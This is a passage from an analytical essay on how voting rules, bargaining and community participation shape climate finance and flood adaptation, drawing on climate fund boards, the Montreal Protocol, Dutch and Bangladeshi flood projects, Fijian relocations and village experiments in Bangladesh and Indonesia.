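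| Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol | 14, half for each group | Two-thirds, and a majority of each group | 10, with at least 4 from each group | 4 from one group, or any 5 |

The Adaptation Fund pays for projects such as irrigation and flood warnings. Governments created it under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and are moving it to the 2015 Paris Agreement. Libnanews' *After COP31, how to finance Lebanon’s adaptation?* reports that they continued that work at the climate conference in Antalya in November 2026. Each of the United Nations' five regional groups has two seats on the fund's board. Small island states and the least developed countries have one each, and developed countries and developing countries each have two more. If rich and poor countries voted against each other, the ten members from developing countries would be one vote short of the eleven needed to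 pass a decision. The four from western and other developed countries would be two short of the six needed to block it, so the two members from eastern Europe would decide the outcome.

The Green Climate Fund is the largest dedicated climate fund. Its 2011 governing instrument gives developed and developing countries twelve board seats each and calls for decisions by consensus, but it left the board to agree on what to do when consensus fails. The board did not adopt a voting procedure until 2019, and before that a single member could hold up a decision. A proposal supported by all twelve developing-country members now also needs the support of eight of the twelve developed-country members.

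Developing countries have a majority on the board of the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, but it gives them little advantage in a vote. The fund's *Additional rules of procedure of the Board* (2024) reproduces the relevant articles of its governing instrument. Developing countries hold fourteen seats but still need seven votes from developed countries, only one fewer than at the Green Climate Fund. Developed countries would need nine votes from developing countries. Three-quarters of the members, meaning at least twenty, must also be present, so seven members can prevent any decision by staying away.

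Developing countries do not always vote together, either. Small islands and the least developed countries have two reserved seats each, and those four members need two allies to block anything. When the board met in Barbados in April 2025, developed countries wanted to guarantee these two groups at least half of the first grants. Many developing countries preferred a looser target, according to The New Indian Express' *$250M put on plate for $400B climate crisis* (2025), but the board adopted the guarantee.

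The Global Environment Facility funds work on climate, biodiversity and other environmental problems. In a formal vote, each council member casts the votes of the countries he or she represents. A proposal passes only if the countries supporting it make up 60% of the membership and have given 60% of all contributions. The first requirement protects poor countries, which are numerous, and the second protects donors. Because a handful of rich countries have given most of the money, a few of them can block a decision that every other member supports.

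### Observers without a vote

Most people affected by these decisions have no seat on any board, and their governments may not represent their views. The funds admit some of these people's organisations as observers. The Green Climate Fund has four "active observers", two from civil society and two from business, who may speak at board meetings but not vote. The governing instrument of the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage provides for active observers, including young people, women, Indigenous Peoples and environmental groups.

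Observers had a modest part in designing that fund. A committee of ten members from developed countries and fourteen from developing ones drew up the plans in 2023. At its first meeting, the committee gave each group of non-governmental organisations ten minutes to speak, and at its second it invited these groups to join a substantive discussion. UNFCCC's *Operationalization of the new funding arrangements for responding to loss and damage* (2023), the committee's own account, also reports that the committee received many written submissions and published them. Anyone can compare these with the text the committee proposed, so the process does fairly well on the second question of the tokenism test. It is harder to establish whether the observers changed much.

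Campaigners had not won at least one of their demands by 2025. They wanted communities hit by disasters to receive money directly rather than through their governments. The board built its first round of grants around government proposals and postponed a programme of small grants.

Observers can also be useful as witnesses who tell voters at home what each country's representative said, provided they have access to the meetings. The fund's draft rules of 2024 would have the board broadcast its meetings online but allow it, in exceptional circumstances, to hold a closed session without observers. Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026) reports that civil society groups complained of a lack of transparency after the board's meeting in July 2026.

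### The Montreal Protocol

The Multilateral Fund came out of a much harder bargain. In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to reduce the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled sprays. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person each year could make the required cuts ten years later than rich countries.

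India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They had done very little of the damage to the ozone layer, and many of their people were about to buy their first refrigerator. Substitutes for CFCs cost more, and Western companies controlled much of the technology. Together the two countries had almost two billion inhabitants. If each person had used 0.3 kilograms of CFCs a year, the total would have been nearly 600,000 tonnes, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986.

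That possibility gave them bargaining power. Rich countries had caused most of the problem but could not solve it alone, because growth in India and China might cancel much of what they achieved. The treaty also put pressure on countries that refused to join, by restricting trade in CFCs with them. A small country that imported its CFCs therefore had a strong reason to join. India and China could hold out longer because they had their own factories and large domestic markets.

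In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up CFCs, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if other countries, mainly China and India, joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

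India and China had reason to worry that the money would stop once they joined. The parties therefore wrote into the treaty that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on the financial help and technology they received. Few treaties link obligations to aid so closely. A developing country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties must then consider its case and may not start proceedings against it in the meantime.

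The London meeting also changed the voting rules. Under the 1987 text, the parties could tighten the limits on a chemical by a two-thirds majority if the countries in favour accounted for at least half of world consumption. This gave the largest consumers, all of them industrialised, something close to a veto. The new rule requires two-thirds of the votes overall and a *double majority*, which is a majority in each of two groups, here the developing countries and all the others.

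The treaty now has about 200 parties, of which roughly 150 are developing countries. A two-thirds majority is 134 votes, so developing countries could pass a decision alone if that were the only requirement. But the double majority means they also need 26 of the roughly 50 developed countries, so 25 of those can block a decision. Among all the parties, the rule therefore mainly protects developed countries. On the Multilateral Fund's smaller executive committee, where each group has seven seats, the rule protects both groups equally. A proposal there needs four votes from each group, which prevents donors from imposing conditions alone and recipients from voting themselves money.

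Developed countries stopped using CFCs in 1996 and developing ones in 2010, apart from a few exempted uses. The fund has received more than four billion dollars. The voting rules explain only part of this success, because industry found substitutes fairly quickly and few companies made the chemicals. Malawi and other small countries got the same grace period and access to the same fund as India and China, although they could never have obtained either by threatening to stay out.

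The residents of Philadelphia had got their seats in a similar way, by showing that they could cause trouble for a plan others wanted. India and China could cause such trouble before they had a vote under the treaty.

### A majority on the board and an empty account

The victims of climate disasters have much less to bargain with. After decades of pressure from developing countries, governments agreed in 2022 to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage. Developing countries then won most of the seats on its board but no control over how much money it would have.

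Climate Funds Update (2026), a research project that tracks climate finance, reports that developing countries wanted the fund to be able to spend at least $100 billion a year, but developed countries refused to discuss its size in the negotiations. They also insisted that contributions be voluntary and that the arrangements involve no liability or compensation. The Green Climate Fund's older governing instrument had at least stated that that fund would receive money from developed countries.

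By autumn 2026, donors had pledged $822 million. Some researchers estimate that developing countries lose around $400 billion a year, so the pledges would cover about eighteen hours of losses. In February 2026, donors had signed agreements for $591 million but had paid in only $445 million, and in July the fund had still received less than $500 million.

Italy, France, Germany and the United Arab Emirates each pledged roughly $100 million, together about half of all pledges. Of the four, only Germany had paid in full by February. France had paid about half of its pledge, the Emirates $15 million and Italy nothing, and the board could not make them pay faster by voting.

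The board could at least decide how to spend what it had, but rich countries had influence there too. Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund* reports that at the Barbados meeting their representatives, though in the minority, got the first round of grants reduced from about $300 million to $250 million. Developing countries had already given way on where to put the fund, accepting the World Bank as host for at least four years despite fearing that it would make the fund less accountable to them. Climate Funds Update reports that this arrangement has since made it more complicated to pay money directly into government budgets.

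The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD) received requests from 119 countries for its first grants, totaling about $2.8 billion. In July 2026 its board raised the sum available to $342 million (FRLD, *The FRLD Board Concludes Ninth Meeting, Advances Resource Mobilization*, 2026), enough for about 12% of the amount requested. The board postponed its first approvals until December. Projects in Jamaica, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Haiti were ready, but almost a hundred requests had arrived on the last day, and the board wanted to review more of them before spending anything. Donors were not solely to blame for the delay, because the fund had hundreds of millions of dollars in its account.

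By November, the loss and damage fund had set aside money for only one country, Nepal, where floods in August had killed more than 1,400 people. It had set aside $20 million. After Nepal sent a special request and other developing countries pressed for an answer, the board held an extraordinary meeting on 22 October. CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* notes that the sum is less than 0.5% of what Nepal's government expects to spend on reconstruction. The board still has to approve a detailed proposal, and AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026) confirmed in November that the fund had not yet paid out any money.

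The comparison with the Green Climate Fund is only weak evidence that donors give less when they have fewer votes. Developing countries hold only half the seats on that fund's board, and in October its *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year* (2026) reported far larger sums. But the fund is also more than a decade older, and it makes loans as well as grants.

The benefit to donors is probably a better explanation. Paying a factory in India to stop using CFCs protected donors' own citizens from skin cancer, whereas most of the benefit of rebuilding a Nepali town stays in Nepal, which cannot make donors worse off if they refuse to pay. The rich countries that signed the London agreement may have foreseen such claims, because the treaty states that the Multilateral Fund is without prejudice to arrangements for other environmental problems.

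## How a measure that protects many can burden a few

Whether a measure like the cut at Lake Manchar goes ahead can depend on the decision rule, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 households live along a river, and floods cost each of them 10 units of money a year. Engineers could divert the water into a district where 100 of these households live. The other 900 would lose nothing, but losses in the district would rise from 10 to 60 per household. In total, the 900 would gain 9,000 a year and the district would lose an extra 5,000.

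### The same diversion under five rules

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Passes | 900 households gain and 100 lose |
| Cost-benefit test | Passes | The gain of 9,000 exceeds the loss of 5,000 |
| Votes in proportion to money at stake | Passes | 900 votes of weight 10 against 100 of weight 50 |
| Veto for the district, no compensation | Fails | Each household there would lose 50 |
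| Veto for the district, with compensation | Can pass | Each of the 900 can pay between 5.56 and 10 |

A majority vote does not measure how much anyone loses. If losses in the district rose to 1,000 per household, the diversion would still pass by 900 to 100, even though the district's extra losses would total 99,000, eleven times the gain.

A *cost-benefit test* avoids that mistake by comparing total gains with total losses. Its usual justification, which goes back to the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, though they don't have to pay. Defenders of the test sometimes add that a household that loses from one project will gain from another. This is more plausible for roads and schools than for floods, where the same people can lose every time.

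Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes leads to the same result if stakes are measured in money. If losses count for more when they fall on poorer people, as in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula, the diversion is voted down once each unit lost in the district counts for more than 1.8 units gained elsewhere.

A veto protects the district, but without compensation the district has no reason to agree to the diversion. Floods then cost the 1,000 households 10,000 a year, instead of 6,000 with the diversion. Compensation makes an agreement possible, because the district needs only 5,000 to be no worse off. That is 5.56 from each of the other 900 households, which would each pay up to 10. If they pay 5.56, they keep the whole net gain of 4,000. If they pay 10, the district gets the whole gain, and each of its households receives 90 for a loss of 50. The two sides have to bargain over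 a payment between these amounts.

### How the bargain can fail

The district in the table acts as one party. If each of its 100 households has its own veto, any of them can become a *hold-out*, someone who refuses a deal that would benefit them, hoping for a better one. If 99 households accept 50 each, or 4,950 in total, the 900 would still gain from paying the last household anything less than 4,050. But every household can reason this way, and if each asks for 100, the total is 10,000 and the project fails. It is also hard to tell a hold-out from someone who really doesn't want to live with the floods at that price, since both say the same thing.

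One remedy is to let the district decide by majority, though 51 households might then accept a price that ruins the other 49. Another is compulsory purchase, where the state takes the land and a court sets the price. No authority can do this between countries, whether the payments are for flood damage or for losses from slowing down AI.

Some of the 900 households may also leave the others to pay. If each contributor gives 10, 500 households are enough to raise 5,000, so up to 400 can refuse and still have dry houses. A government can prevent this with a tax, but the fund for loss and damage cannot, because its contributions are voluntary.

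Even money that everyone has agreed to pay may not arrive. Officials may steal some of it, lawyers and administrators cost money, and some payments go to the wrong people. If half of it is lost, the 900 have to raise 10,000 to deliver 5,000. That is 11.11 each, which is more than the diversion is worth to them, so the bargain fails. With these numbers, the bargain works only if losses stay below about 44%. The district's expectations matter as much as the actual losses, because people who don't expect to be paid have no reason to agree.

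### The farmers of the Overdiepse Polder

High rivers in 1993 and 1995 forced about 200,000 people in the Netherlands to leave their homes, and the Dutch government decided that it could not keep raising its dikes. Its Room for the River programme cost 2.3 billion euros, according to the trade publication Dredging Today (2015). The places officials considered for storing floodwater included the Overdiepse Polder, 550 hectares of low-lying farmland surrounded by dikes, next to the river Meuse. Dutch Water Sector, a website about the country's water industry, reports that the original plan was to abandon the polder, where 17 farming families lived.

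*Understanding water governance from a citizen perspective* (Roth and Winnubst, 2015) describes how, in 2000, two of the farmers thought of rebuilding the farms on *terps*, the artificial mounds on which people in the northern Netherlands lived before there were dikes. The river could then flood the fields, on average once in 25 years, without reaching the houses and cowsheds. The farmers feared years of uncertainty more than the water, and they knew that the government could force them to sell, so they offered to cooperate on four conditions: a key role in the project, a say in the design, compensation for lost land, property and income, and further compensation after each flood. The province of Noord-Brabant accepted.

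Their idea reduced the loss itself, which compensation cannot do. In the example, suppose mounds cost 2,000 a year and lower the district's losses from 60 to 20 per household. The remaining extra losses come to 1,000, so the 900 need only 3,000 to cover both the mounds and compensation. If half the money disappeared, they would have to raise 6,000, still well below their gain of 9,000.

There was room for only eight to ten mounds, so at least seven of the farmers had to leave. A survey of the residents had left two options open, the mounds and a dike across the middle of the polder. The farmers' representatives nevertheless told the province that everyone supported the mounds. One of the four board members resigned, apparently because of this, and another left later. The province had promised equal rights and equal opportunities, but in 2007 it gave priority to farmers who owned land where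 the mounds would stand. The mounds were for dairy farms, which ruled out the only pig farmer from the start. Neighbours who used to lend each other tools and go to each other's birthdays began to see each other mainly at project meetings.

Some farmers behaved much like the hold-outs in the example. One claimed a mound although he intended to leave, another kept adding conditions, and several put off their decision until the deadline for expropriation approached. A few may have wanted more money, but others had good reasons to hesitate. A new farm could take 50 years to pay for itself, and parents of school-age children could not know whether any child would want to take it over. The national water agency, Rijkswaterstaat, also caused delays. Roth and Winnubst report that it deliberately held up the project until 2004, apparently because its officials disliked sharing control.

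Workers finished lowering the river dike by three metres in September 2015. Eight new dairy farms stand on the mounds, so the farmers' plan saved about half of the original 17. The province bought out all the farmers, but the money didn't cover the larger herds most of them wanted. This doesn't prove that the province paid too little, since a bigger farm is more than a replacement for the old one.

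The imbalance was greater in the Noordwaard, another polder in the programme. According to official figures in the Green European Journal, the project made more than 60,000 people safer, while fewer than 100 households had to move away or onto mounds. At least 600 people therefore benefited for each household that had to move, compared with nine households for each one in the example. So many beneficiaries can easily afford generous compensation, although a household that refuses to move could also demand a great deal from them.

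Accounts differ on what the Noordwaard's residents received. Dutch Water Sector reports that they stopped resisting after officials promised that everyone could stay in the polder and that farmers who left would get full compensation. The Green European Journal reports that people who had to leave their houses received the pre-project market value and no other financial help. Market value is often too little, because people who have not put their house up for sale usually value it at more than a buyer would pay. In the end, 22 of 60 households and eight of 25 farmers remained.

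Frank and Monique Pluym lost their house and car repair shop to another Dutch river project and bargained with the government for 11 years. They told The World (2016), an American radio programme, that the compensation was good. The programme presents the couple as ambassadors for the project, so others may have been less satisfied.

### Tidal basins in Bangladesh

From the 1960s, engineers in southwestern Bangladesh surrounded low-lying land with embankments to keep out salt water. The embankments also kept out the tides that used to carry silt onto the fields. The silt settled in the rivers instead, and by the 1980s rainwater could no longer drain away. Around 1990, people living near Beel Dakatia (a *beel* is a shallow basin that usually holds water all year) broke the embankment against the wishes of the Bangladesh Water Development Board, and some died in the clashes that followed. After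 the breach, muddy water entered the beel at high tide and left its silt there, which raised the land. At low tide, the water rushing out deepened the river, so other beels along it drained better too. Engineers later adopted the method as *tidal river management*.

The farmers in an open beel carry most of the burden, because they cannot plant anything there until the embankment closes again. Unlike the district in the example, they end up with higher and better-drained land. But in the meantime, many have to drive vans or look for work in mills to earn a living.

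The water board opened Beel Khuksia in 2006. *The impact of decision-making on conflict* (Nath, Shams and colleagues, 2022), which compares five beels, reports that the board relied on detailed scientific studies and ignored residents' views on when and where to cut. Drainage improved mainly near the opening. The villagers' own cuts elsewhere, based on local knowledge, had worked better.

Compensation also went badly. De Die's master's thesis *Tidal River Management* (2013) gives the official rate as 48,000 taka a year per *bigha* (about a third of an acre), or a little under 600 dollars at the time. Very few farmers received it. The board had planned to keep the basin open for three years, but it was still open after about seven. If each household in the example had received 150 in advance for three years of extra losses, it would have lost another 200 by the end of the seventh year.

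The board wanted to open neighbouring Beel Kapalia next, for five years. On 2 June 2012, a member of parliament and senior engineers went there for the cut and met an angry crowd. One of the engineers later put the crowd at 100 to 150 people, while residents put it at up to 5,000. Protesters burned twelve official cars, several officials needed hospital treatment, and the board postponed the project.

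Few of the protesters seem to have objected to tidal basins themselves. De Die estimates that 95% of the people with land in Beel Kapalia favoured one. A local politician who helped organise the protest considered the method the only way to keep the area drained, but he opposed the cut until there was a proper compensation system. Farmers had to apply to a district office about 40 kilometres away, with complicated forms that many could not read and ownership papers that many did not have. Some farmed what officials called "enemy land", which Hindu families had abandoned after the partition of India and Muslim neighbours had taken over without registering it. These farmers could not claim anything and risked losing the land for good. Residents had also seen how long Beel Khuksia stayed open, and they wanted embankments around their villages first.

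The bargain at Beel Khuksia failed through leakage, as in the example, but the leakage was far above the 44% that the example's bargain could survive. For the farmers, nearly all the money had disappeared, and it made little difference to them whether someone had stolen it or never paid it out.

It is less clear who the opponents were. De Die describes them as a small group, mostly shrimp farmers who had leased land for several years. Nath and colleagues describe much broader opposition, especially among poor people, and count landowners among the supporters. Neither account is based on a representative sample. De Die found only two opponents in 63 interviews, which is few for a place where there had just been a riot, and the residents Nath and colleagues interviewed were all men of about 60. Both accounts agree that compensation was a large part of the problem.

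At Beel Pakhimara, on another river, the water board first made the same mistakes. Residents went to court, the board brought criminal charges against some of them, and soldiers could not calm the situation. The board then sought mediation from a local organisation that residents had trusted for decades. The organisation negotiated with both sides, arranged for some displaced families to move to a new village, and helped people with their claims at the land office. The board opened the embankment in 2015, four years late.

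Nath and colleagues conclude that a mediator trusted by both sides can resolve such conflicts. That seems likely, but Beel Pakhimara is only one case, and poorer residents there remained dissatisfied. An election promise by the prime minister may also have given officials a stronger reason to make the project work. One of the study's four authors works for Uttaran, a Bangladeshi non-governmental organisation active in the region, and may view such groups favourably.

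The hazard remained after the failure at Beel Kapalia. The Business Standard's *3 decades on, a man-made waterlogging crisis lingers in Bhabadaha* reports that fields in the surrounding area still don't drain properly. Residents complain that pumps, the government's latest remedy, have mainly helped people who were already privileged.

### A village that asked to move

Vunidogoloa, a coastal village of about 140 people in Fiji, moved to higher ground in 2014. According to *Planned Relocation and Health*, it was the first village in the country to move away from an environmental danger with government support. The residents had asked the government for help in 2006, after sea walls failed and floods and erosion got worse. The new site is two kilometres inland on their own clan's land, so nobody had to sell or give up land to strangers. SPREP, the environmental organisation of the Pacific island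 states, reports that the government spent more than 800,000 US dollars on 30 houses, fish ponds, farms and other projects. That is roughly 5,700 dollars per resident.

Agreement was easier here than in the example because the households that gave up their old homes were the same ones that escaped the sea. Taxpayers elsewhere also covered much of the cost.

Even so, some villagers gained more than others. Every new house had its own tap, so women no longer had to wait at the communal one (Scholars Strategy Network, 2017). Old people found it harder to walk to church or visit friends on the steeper ground. Less is known about the long-term effects of such moves. *Climate change and the planned relocation of people* (McMichael, Powell and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews and other evidence collected in Vunidogoloa from 2015 on, notes that no earlier study had followed a relocated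 community over time.

The Government of Fiji (2023) has since published procedures under which officials should first try every other way of protecting a community, and any decision to relocate should involve all its members. PreventionWeb's *From relocation to dignity* reports that training for officials now covers the shortcomings of earlier relocations.

### Cities that protected some people and displaced others

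Residents often have much less influence in large cities. Anguelovski, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Equity Impacts of Urban Land Use Planning for Climate Adaptation*, examined Boston, New Orleans, Medellín, Santiago, Manila, Jakarta, Surat and Dhaka. Between 2011 and 2015, they interviewed officials and other people involved, and they concluded that land use plans can worsen inequality in both rich and poor countries. They distinguish *acts of commission*, which harm or displace poor people, from *acts of omission*, which protect others but leave poor people out.

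Manila's flood plans, an example of commission, include moving 125,000 households from the banks of waterways to surrounding provinces. Jakarta planned a giant sea wall and a new city for 1.5 million people on reclaimed land in the bay, while projects to dredge its rivers and canals required evicting slum dwellers. Medellín wanted to limit building on its hillsides with a green belt and to relocate poor people who lived there.

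Such measures can become *maladaptation*, which leaves some people more exposed to harm than before. The diversion in the example is maladaptation for the district, even though it reduces the total damage. The plans for Manila are harder to judge because the riverbanks flood. Moving away may save people's lives, but they may lose their jobs, and whether they end up better off depends heavily on what they find in the new place.

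A veto is less effective at preventing acts of omission. Suppose the city builds a dike that protects the 900 households and leaves losses in the district at 10. Nobody is worse off, so the district can't use a right to block harmful projects and has no claim to compensation. But it gets no protection from a dike that its taxes may have helped pay for. Anguelovski and colleagues found unequal access to flood protection in New Orleans and Dhaka.

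*Climate Adaptation Plans Can Worsen Unequal Urban Vulnerability*, the researchers' summary of their study in The Nature of Cities, notes that few studies had asked who benefits from adaptation. The researchers chose well-known cities that had begun to adapt early, to find out how plans can harm disadvantaged people. The study therefore cannot show how often this happens, and some of the plans had not been carried out.

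### What the numbers leave out

The district's extra loss of 50 per household covers things like ruined furniture and crops, but not the loss of attachment to a place. If living with the floods, or having to leave because of them, also causes each household such a loss, and the household would value it at more than 40 a year, the district's total loss exceeds 9,000 and the diversion fails the cost-benefit test.

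Economists can try to measure such losses. Researchers in Fiji asked villagers to choose between imaginary relocations that differed in the distance from the old village, the quality of the roads and what would happen to the burial grounds. With enough of these choices, economists can estimate how much road quality people would give up to keep their graves. This is better than assigning the graves no value, but some people may refuse to trade them for any road, and it isn't obvious how to value their loss.

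The example also starts with 1,000 households that lose the same amount, and leaves out why 100 of them live where the water can go. In a real city, they may live there because they could not afford anything else or because an earlier government moved them there. Measuring damage in money adds to the unfairness, because poor people own little of monetary value and so their losses look small. Anguelovski and colleagues call it a double injustice when people who did little to cause climate change bear the burdens of adaptation and receive few of its benefits.

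Compensation can also confirm an old injustice. If the government had paid the farmers on the "enemy land" at Beel Kapalia, it would have treated them as the rightful users of fields that other families had lost. If it had paid only people with papers, poor farmers who had worked the land for decades would have received nothing. Either way, the government would have had to make a judgement about the past, which it could not do by counting the bighas under water.

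Finally, someone decides which options to compare. The Pacific Community (2016), a regional development organisation, studied the costs and benefits of five options for Narikoso, another Fijian village threatened by the sea: moving everyone, moving the houses in a "red zone", moving only the front row, building a new sea wall, or doing nothing more. Part of the village moved in 2020. Such a study can identify the best option only from those on its list. In the Overdiepse Polder, the farmers got the mounds added to the list, which probably helped those who stayed more than a vote on the original plan would have.

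### Participation, money and law

Participation is most useful where officials lack information. At Beel Kapalia, residents and non-governmental organisations proposed that the lowest level of local government pay the compensation, because it knew who farmed which land. This was a sensible and probably cheap improvement. They wrote to the prime minister's office about it several times but had received no answer by the time de Die finished the thesis.

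Participants can also settle questions that have no technically correct answer. The 900 households and the district could agree on how to share the net gain of 4,000, or decide that old people should get first choice of new houses. A fair process may make people more willing to accept the result, though a few cases are not enough to establish whether participation generally improves results.

Other problems need law. A meeting cannot give farmers secure title to unregistered land, and a promise to close a tidal basin after five years is worth little unless someone can enforce it. When owners refuse to sell, only the state can force a sale, and only a court or another independent body can ensure a fair price. The law also has to protect minorities within the affected group. The farmers' representatives in the Overdiepse Polder gained influence over the project, but in time they mainly helped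 the farmers who were staying.

Compensation may not be enough without participation. *Is the coastal future green, grey or hybrid?* compares relocation in Germany and Austria. After a flood killed five people in the German town of Simbach, 11 households moved to make room for flood defences. The move succeeded because of extensive personal conversations and compensation. Relocation in Austria went less well, mainly because officials involved residents too little and were too inflexible about compensation.

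But participation cannot replace money. The same study mentions a Fijian plan to relocate about 800 villages. If each move cost as much as the one from Vunidogoloa, the total would be around 640 million dollars, or more than 700 dollars for every person in Fiji. This is only a rough estimate, because costs will vary and most villages may never have to move. Mahendra Kumar, the head of Fiji's climate change division, said that his government worked with communities throughout the process but would have to ask other countries for help with the costs.

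## Whether participation improves results

The farmers' plan for the Overdiepse Polder saved eight farms, and a trusted local organisation helped get the embankment at Beel Pakhimara opened, but nobody can know how either project would have gone if officials had decided alone. People can also disagree about what counts as a better result. Participation might reduce the harm from a hazard, spread burdens and benefits more fairly, or only make people more willing to accept the decision. These do not always go together, since residents may resent a dike that saves their lives or be happy with one that leaves their poorest neighbours unprotected.

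### Why successful projects prove little

Most evidence for participation comes from projects whose organisers or residents chose it. This evidence has a *selection problem*. As Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib (2017) note in *Community Participation in Decision-Making*, it cannot separate the influence of participation from that of whatever led people to choose it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that projects succeed in 80% of friendly villages and 40% of quarrelsome ones, no matter who makes the decisions. Aid agencies prefer to try participation in friendly villages, so three-quarters of participatory projects are in friendly villages and three-quarters of the others are in quarrelsome ones. Participatory projects then succeed 70% of the time and the others 50%. Participation seems to add 20 percentage points, although it has no effect. Participation can also look less effective than it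 is if officials involve residents only after a project has met with resistance, as at Beel Pakhimara.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing at random which villages get a say. The two groups then have roughly the same share of friendly and quarrelsome villages, and other differences also tend to balance out, including those nobody measured. In the example, both groups would succeed about 60% of the time. Random assignment needs a fair number of villages, because a few could differ by luck. It also shows only the average effect in the places studied, which may not hold elsewhere. Case studies are better than experiments for tracing how a particular decision was made.

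### Safe water in Bangladesh

Arsenic from the ground contaminates many wells in rural Bangladesh. Deeper wells can provide safe water, but a village has to decide where to put them, and a well on private land is of little use to neighbours if the owner keeps them out. Habib, Madajewicz and Tompsett (2023), in *When Does Community Participation in Decision-Making Improve Outcomes?*, describe an experiment in which a Bangladeshi non-governmental organisation offered villages up to three safe wells each. Every village had to raise about 15% of the cost of each well it wanted. The villages differed in how they made the decision:

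- In the *top-down* process, the organisation's staff gathered information from residents and then chose the sites themselves.
- In the *unregulated* process, the village had up to two weeks to choose in any way it liked.
- In the *consensus* process, the village had to choose at an open meeting that included women and poor people, and everyone had to agree.

The researchers compared 107 villages that received the offer with 84 that did not, surveying households in 2007 and again in late 2010 or early 2011. On average, the share of households using safe water rose by 14 percentage points with the top-down process, 15 with the unregulated one and 27 with consensus. Letting villages decide in their own way therefore made no difference on average compared with the top-down process. The abstract of the team's 2021 journal article, which the AEA RCT Registry reproduces, gives the advantage of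 consensus over the top-down process as about 80%.

The average conceals a large difference between the two regions, Gopalganj and Matlab.

| Process | Gain in Gopalganj, in percentage points | Gain in Matlab, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 21 | 10 |
| Unregulated | 19 | 12 |
| Consensus | 42 | 14 |

Consensus doubled the programme's effect in Gopalganj and hardly changed it in Matlab. If the consensus and unregulated processes worked equally well in Gopalganj, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The differences in Matlab could easily be due to chance. Each region had its own team, which ran all three processes there. Habib and colleagues cannot rule out that the Gopalganj team was better at running consensus meetings, but they think this unlikely because some staff changed over the two years while the differences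 between the processes showed no trend.

In Matlab, the experiment's project director offered the programme to every village in one area instead of following the random list. This weakens the comparison there between villages with and without the programme, but the researchers still assigned the three processes at random. They also left out 17 villages in Gopalganj where a layer of rock made safe wells impossible.

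Whether people drink safe water is a more direct measure of reduced harm than most studies of participation use, though it doesn't measure health itself. The researchers relied on households' reports about their water, which largely matched the interviewers' own assessments. Cocciolo, Ghisolfi and colleagues (2021) tested the water itself in a later programme of community wells in Bangladesh, reported in *Do Community Water Sources Provide Safe Drinking Water?*. Exposure to arsenic fell but faecal contamination did not, so a decision can reduce the hazard it addresses and leave another unchanged.

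### How the researchers found elite capture

The unregulated process did badly largely because of *elite capture*, in which influential people take control of a decision or keep its benefits for themselves. Staff did not watch these villages decide, so the researchers had to infer what had happened. In group discussions afterwards, residents said a few influential people, usually men, had made the choice in closed meetings.

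The pattern of contributions supported this account. Madajewicz and colleagues found that fewer households had contributed to each well than under the other two processes, and more often one influential person had paid the village's entire share. Contributing mattered because residents who had not paid felt uncomfortable using the well. What people said, who paid and who used the water all pointed to the same explanation, though none of this is direct proof.

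The top-down process had a different weakness. Staff put wells on public land whenever they could, to stop anyone from taking them over. Public land is scarce in these villages, so people had to walk further. Residents knew of better sites, and they knew which neighbours would let others use a well on their land.

Among people who did not use the new wells, access to safe water rose only under the consensus rule. The most likely explanation is that people who lived too far from a proposed well to use it withheld their agreement until the owner of an existing safe well let them use that one. If so, they exchanged their consent for compensation, as the flood-prone district in the earlier example could do with a veto.

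### When people bother to object

Habib and colleagues offer a simple model to explain why consensus worked in one region and not in the other. One powerful household lives at one end of a village and *N* other households at the other. Each household gains *a* from safe water, loses *d* if it has to walk to the far end, and loses *g* if neighbours come onto its land to fetch water, where *a* > *d* > *g*. The powerful household proposes a site. Any other household can veto it but loses *V* by doing so, which stands for whatever the powerful household might do to it later.

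Let *N* be 9, *a* 10, *d* 4 and *g* 1. If a selfish powerful household puts the well on its own land and keeps everyone else out, it gains 10 and the others gain nothing. If the well goes on the land of a generous neighbour at the other end, the total gain is (*N* + 1)*a* − *d* − *g*, or 95, but the powerful household gets only 6. It will therefore choose its own land unless somebody stops it. Suppose a veto costs 7. Each of the others would gain about 10 from moving the well, so at least one of them will object. The powerful household knows this, so it proposes the better site from the start.

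Now suppose the village already has some fairly safe water, so that *a* is only 5. The open well would still bring the village 45 in total, compared with 5 for the closed one. But no single household would gain more than about 5 from objecting, which is less than the 7 it would lose by doing so, so nobody objects and the powerful family gets its private well by unanimous agreement.

This fits the two regions, since people in Matlab had much better access to safe water before the programme. In the quarter of villages where the consensus process achieved least, people built as many wells as elsewhere, but the wells were poorly located or controlled by elites. Statistical comparisons of individual villages point the same way but are too imprecise to be conclusive, and the regions also differed in wealth, religion and much else. The model is most useful for showing that people who stay silent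 at a meeting may be afraid or have little at stake, rather than agree.

### A vote or a meeting in Indonesia

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) compared two ways of choosing local projects, such as roads and irrigation, to propose for funding. Olken randomly assigned 17 Indonesian villages to decide by a vote of all adults and 32 to decide in the usual way, at meetings of representatives. Each village chose one general project, and its women chose a second. Ideas for both projects came from small gatherings in each hamlet, so the experiment changed only how people chose among the ideas.

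On average, 807 villagers voted, or 79% of those eligible, while about 48 attended a typical meeting. Olken points out that voting took about ten minutes while a meeting took three hours, which matters to people who cannot afford to miss work.

Yet the vote did not change the type of general project that villages chose. It shifted these projects towards smaller and more central hamlets, but not towards poorer ones. The women's projects did move to poorer hamlets, but they also came closer to village leaders' preference for more roads. Olken suggests that leaders had more influence over the original list of ideas in poor hamlets. When poor women could vote, they may have preferred a leader's project nearby to a better one too far away to use.

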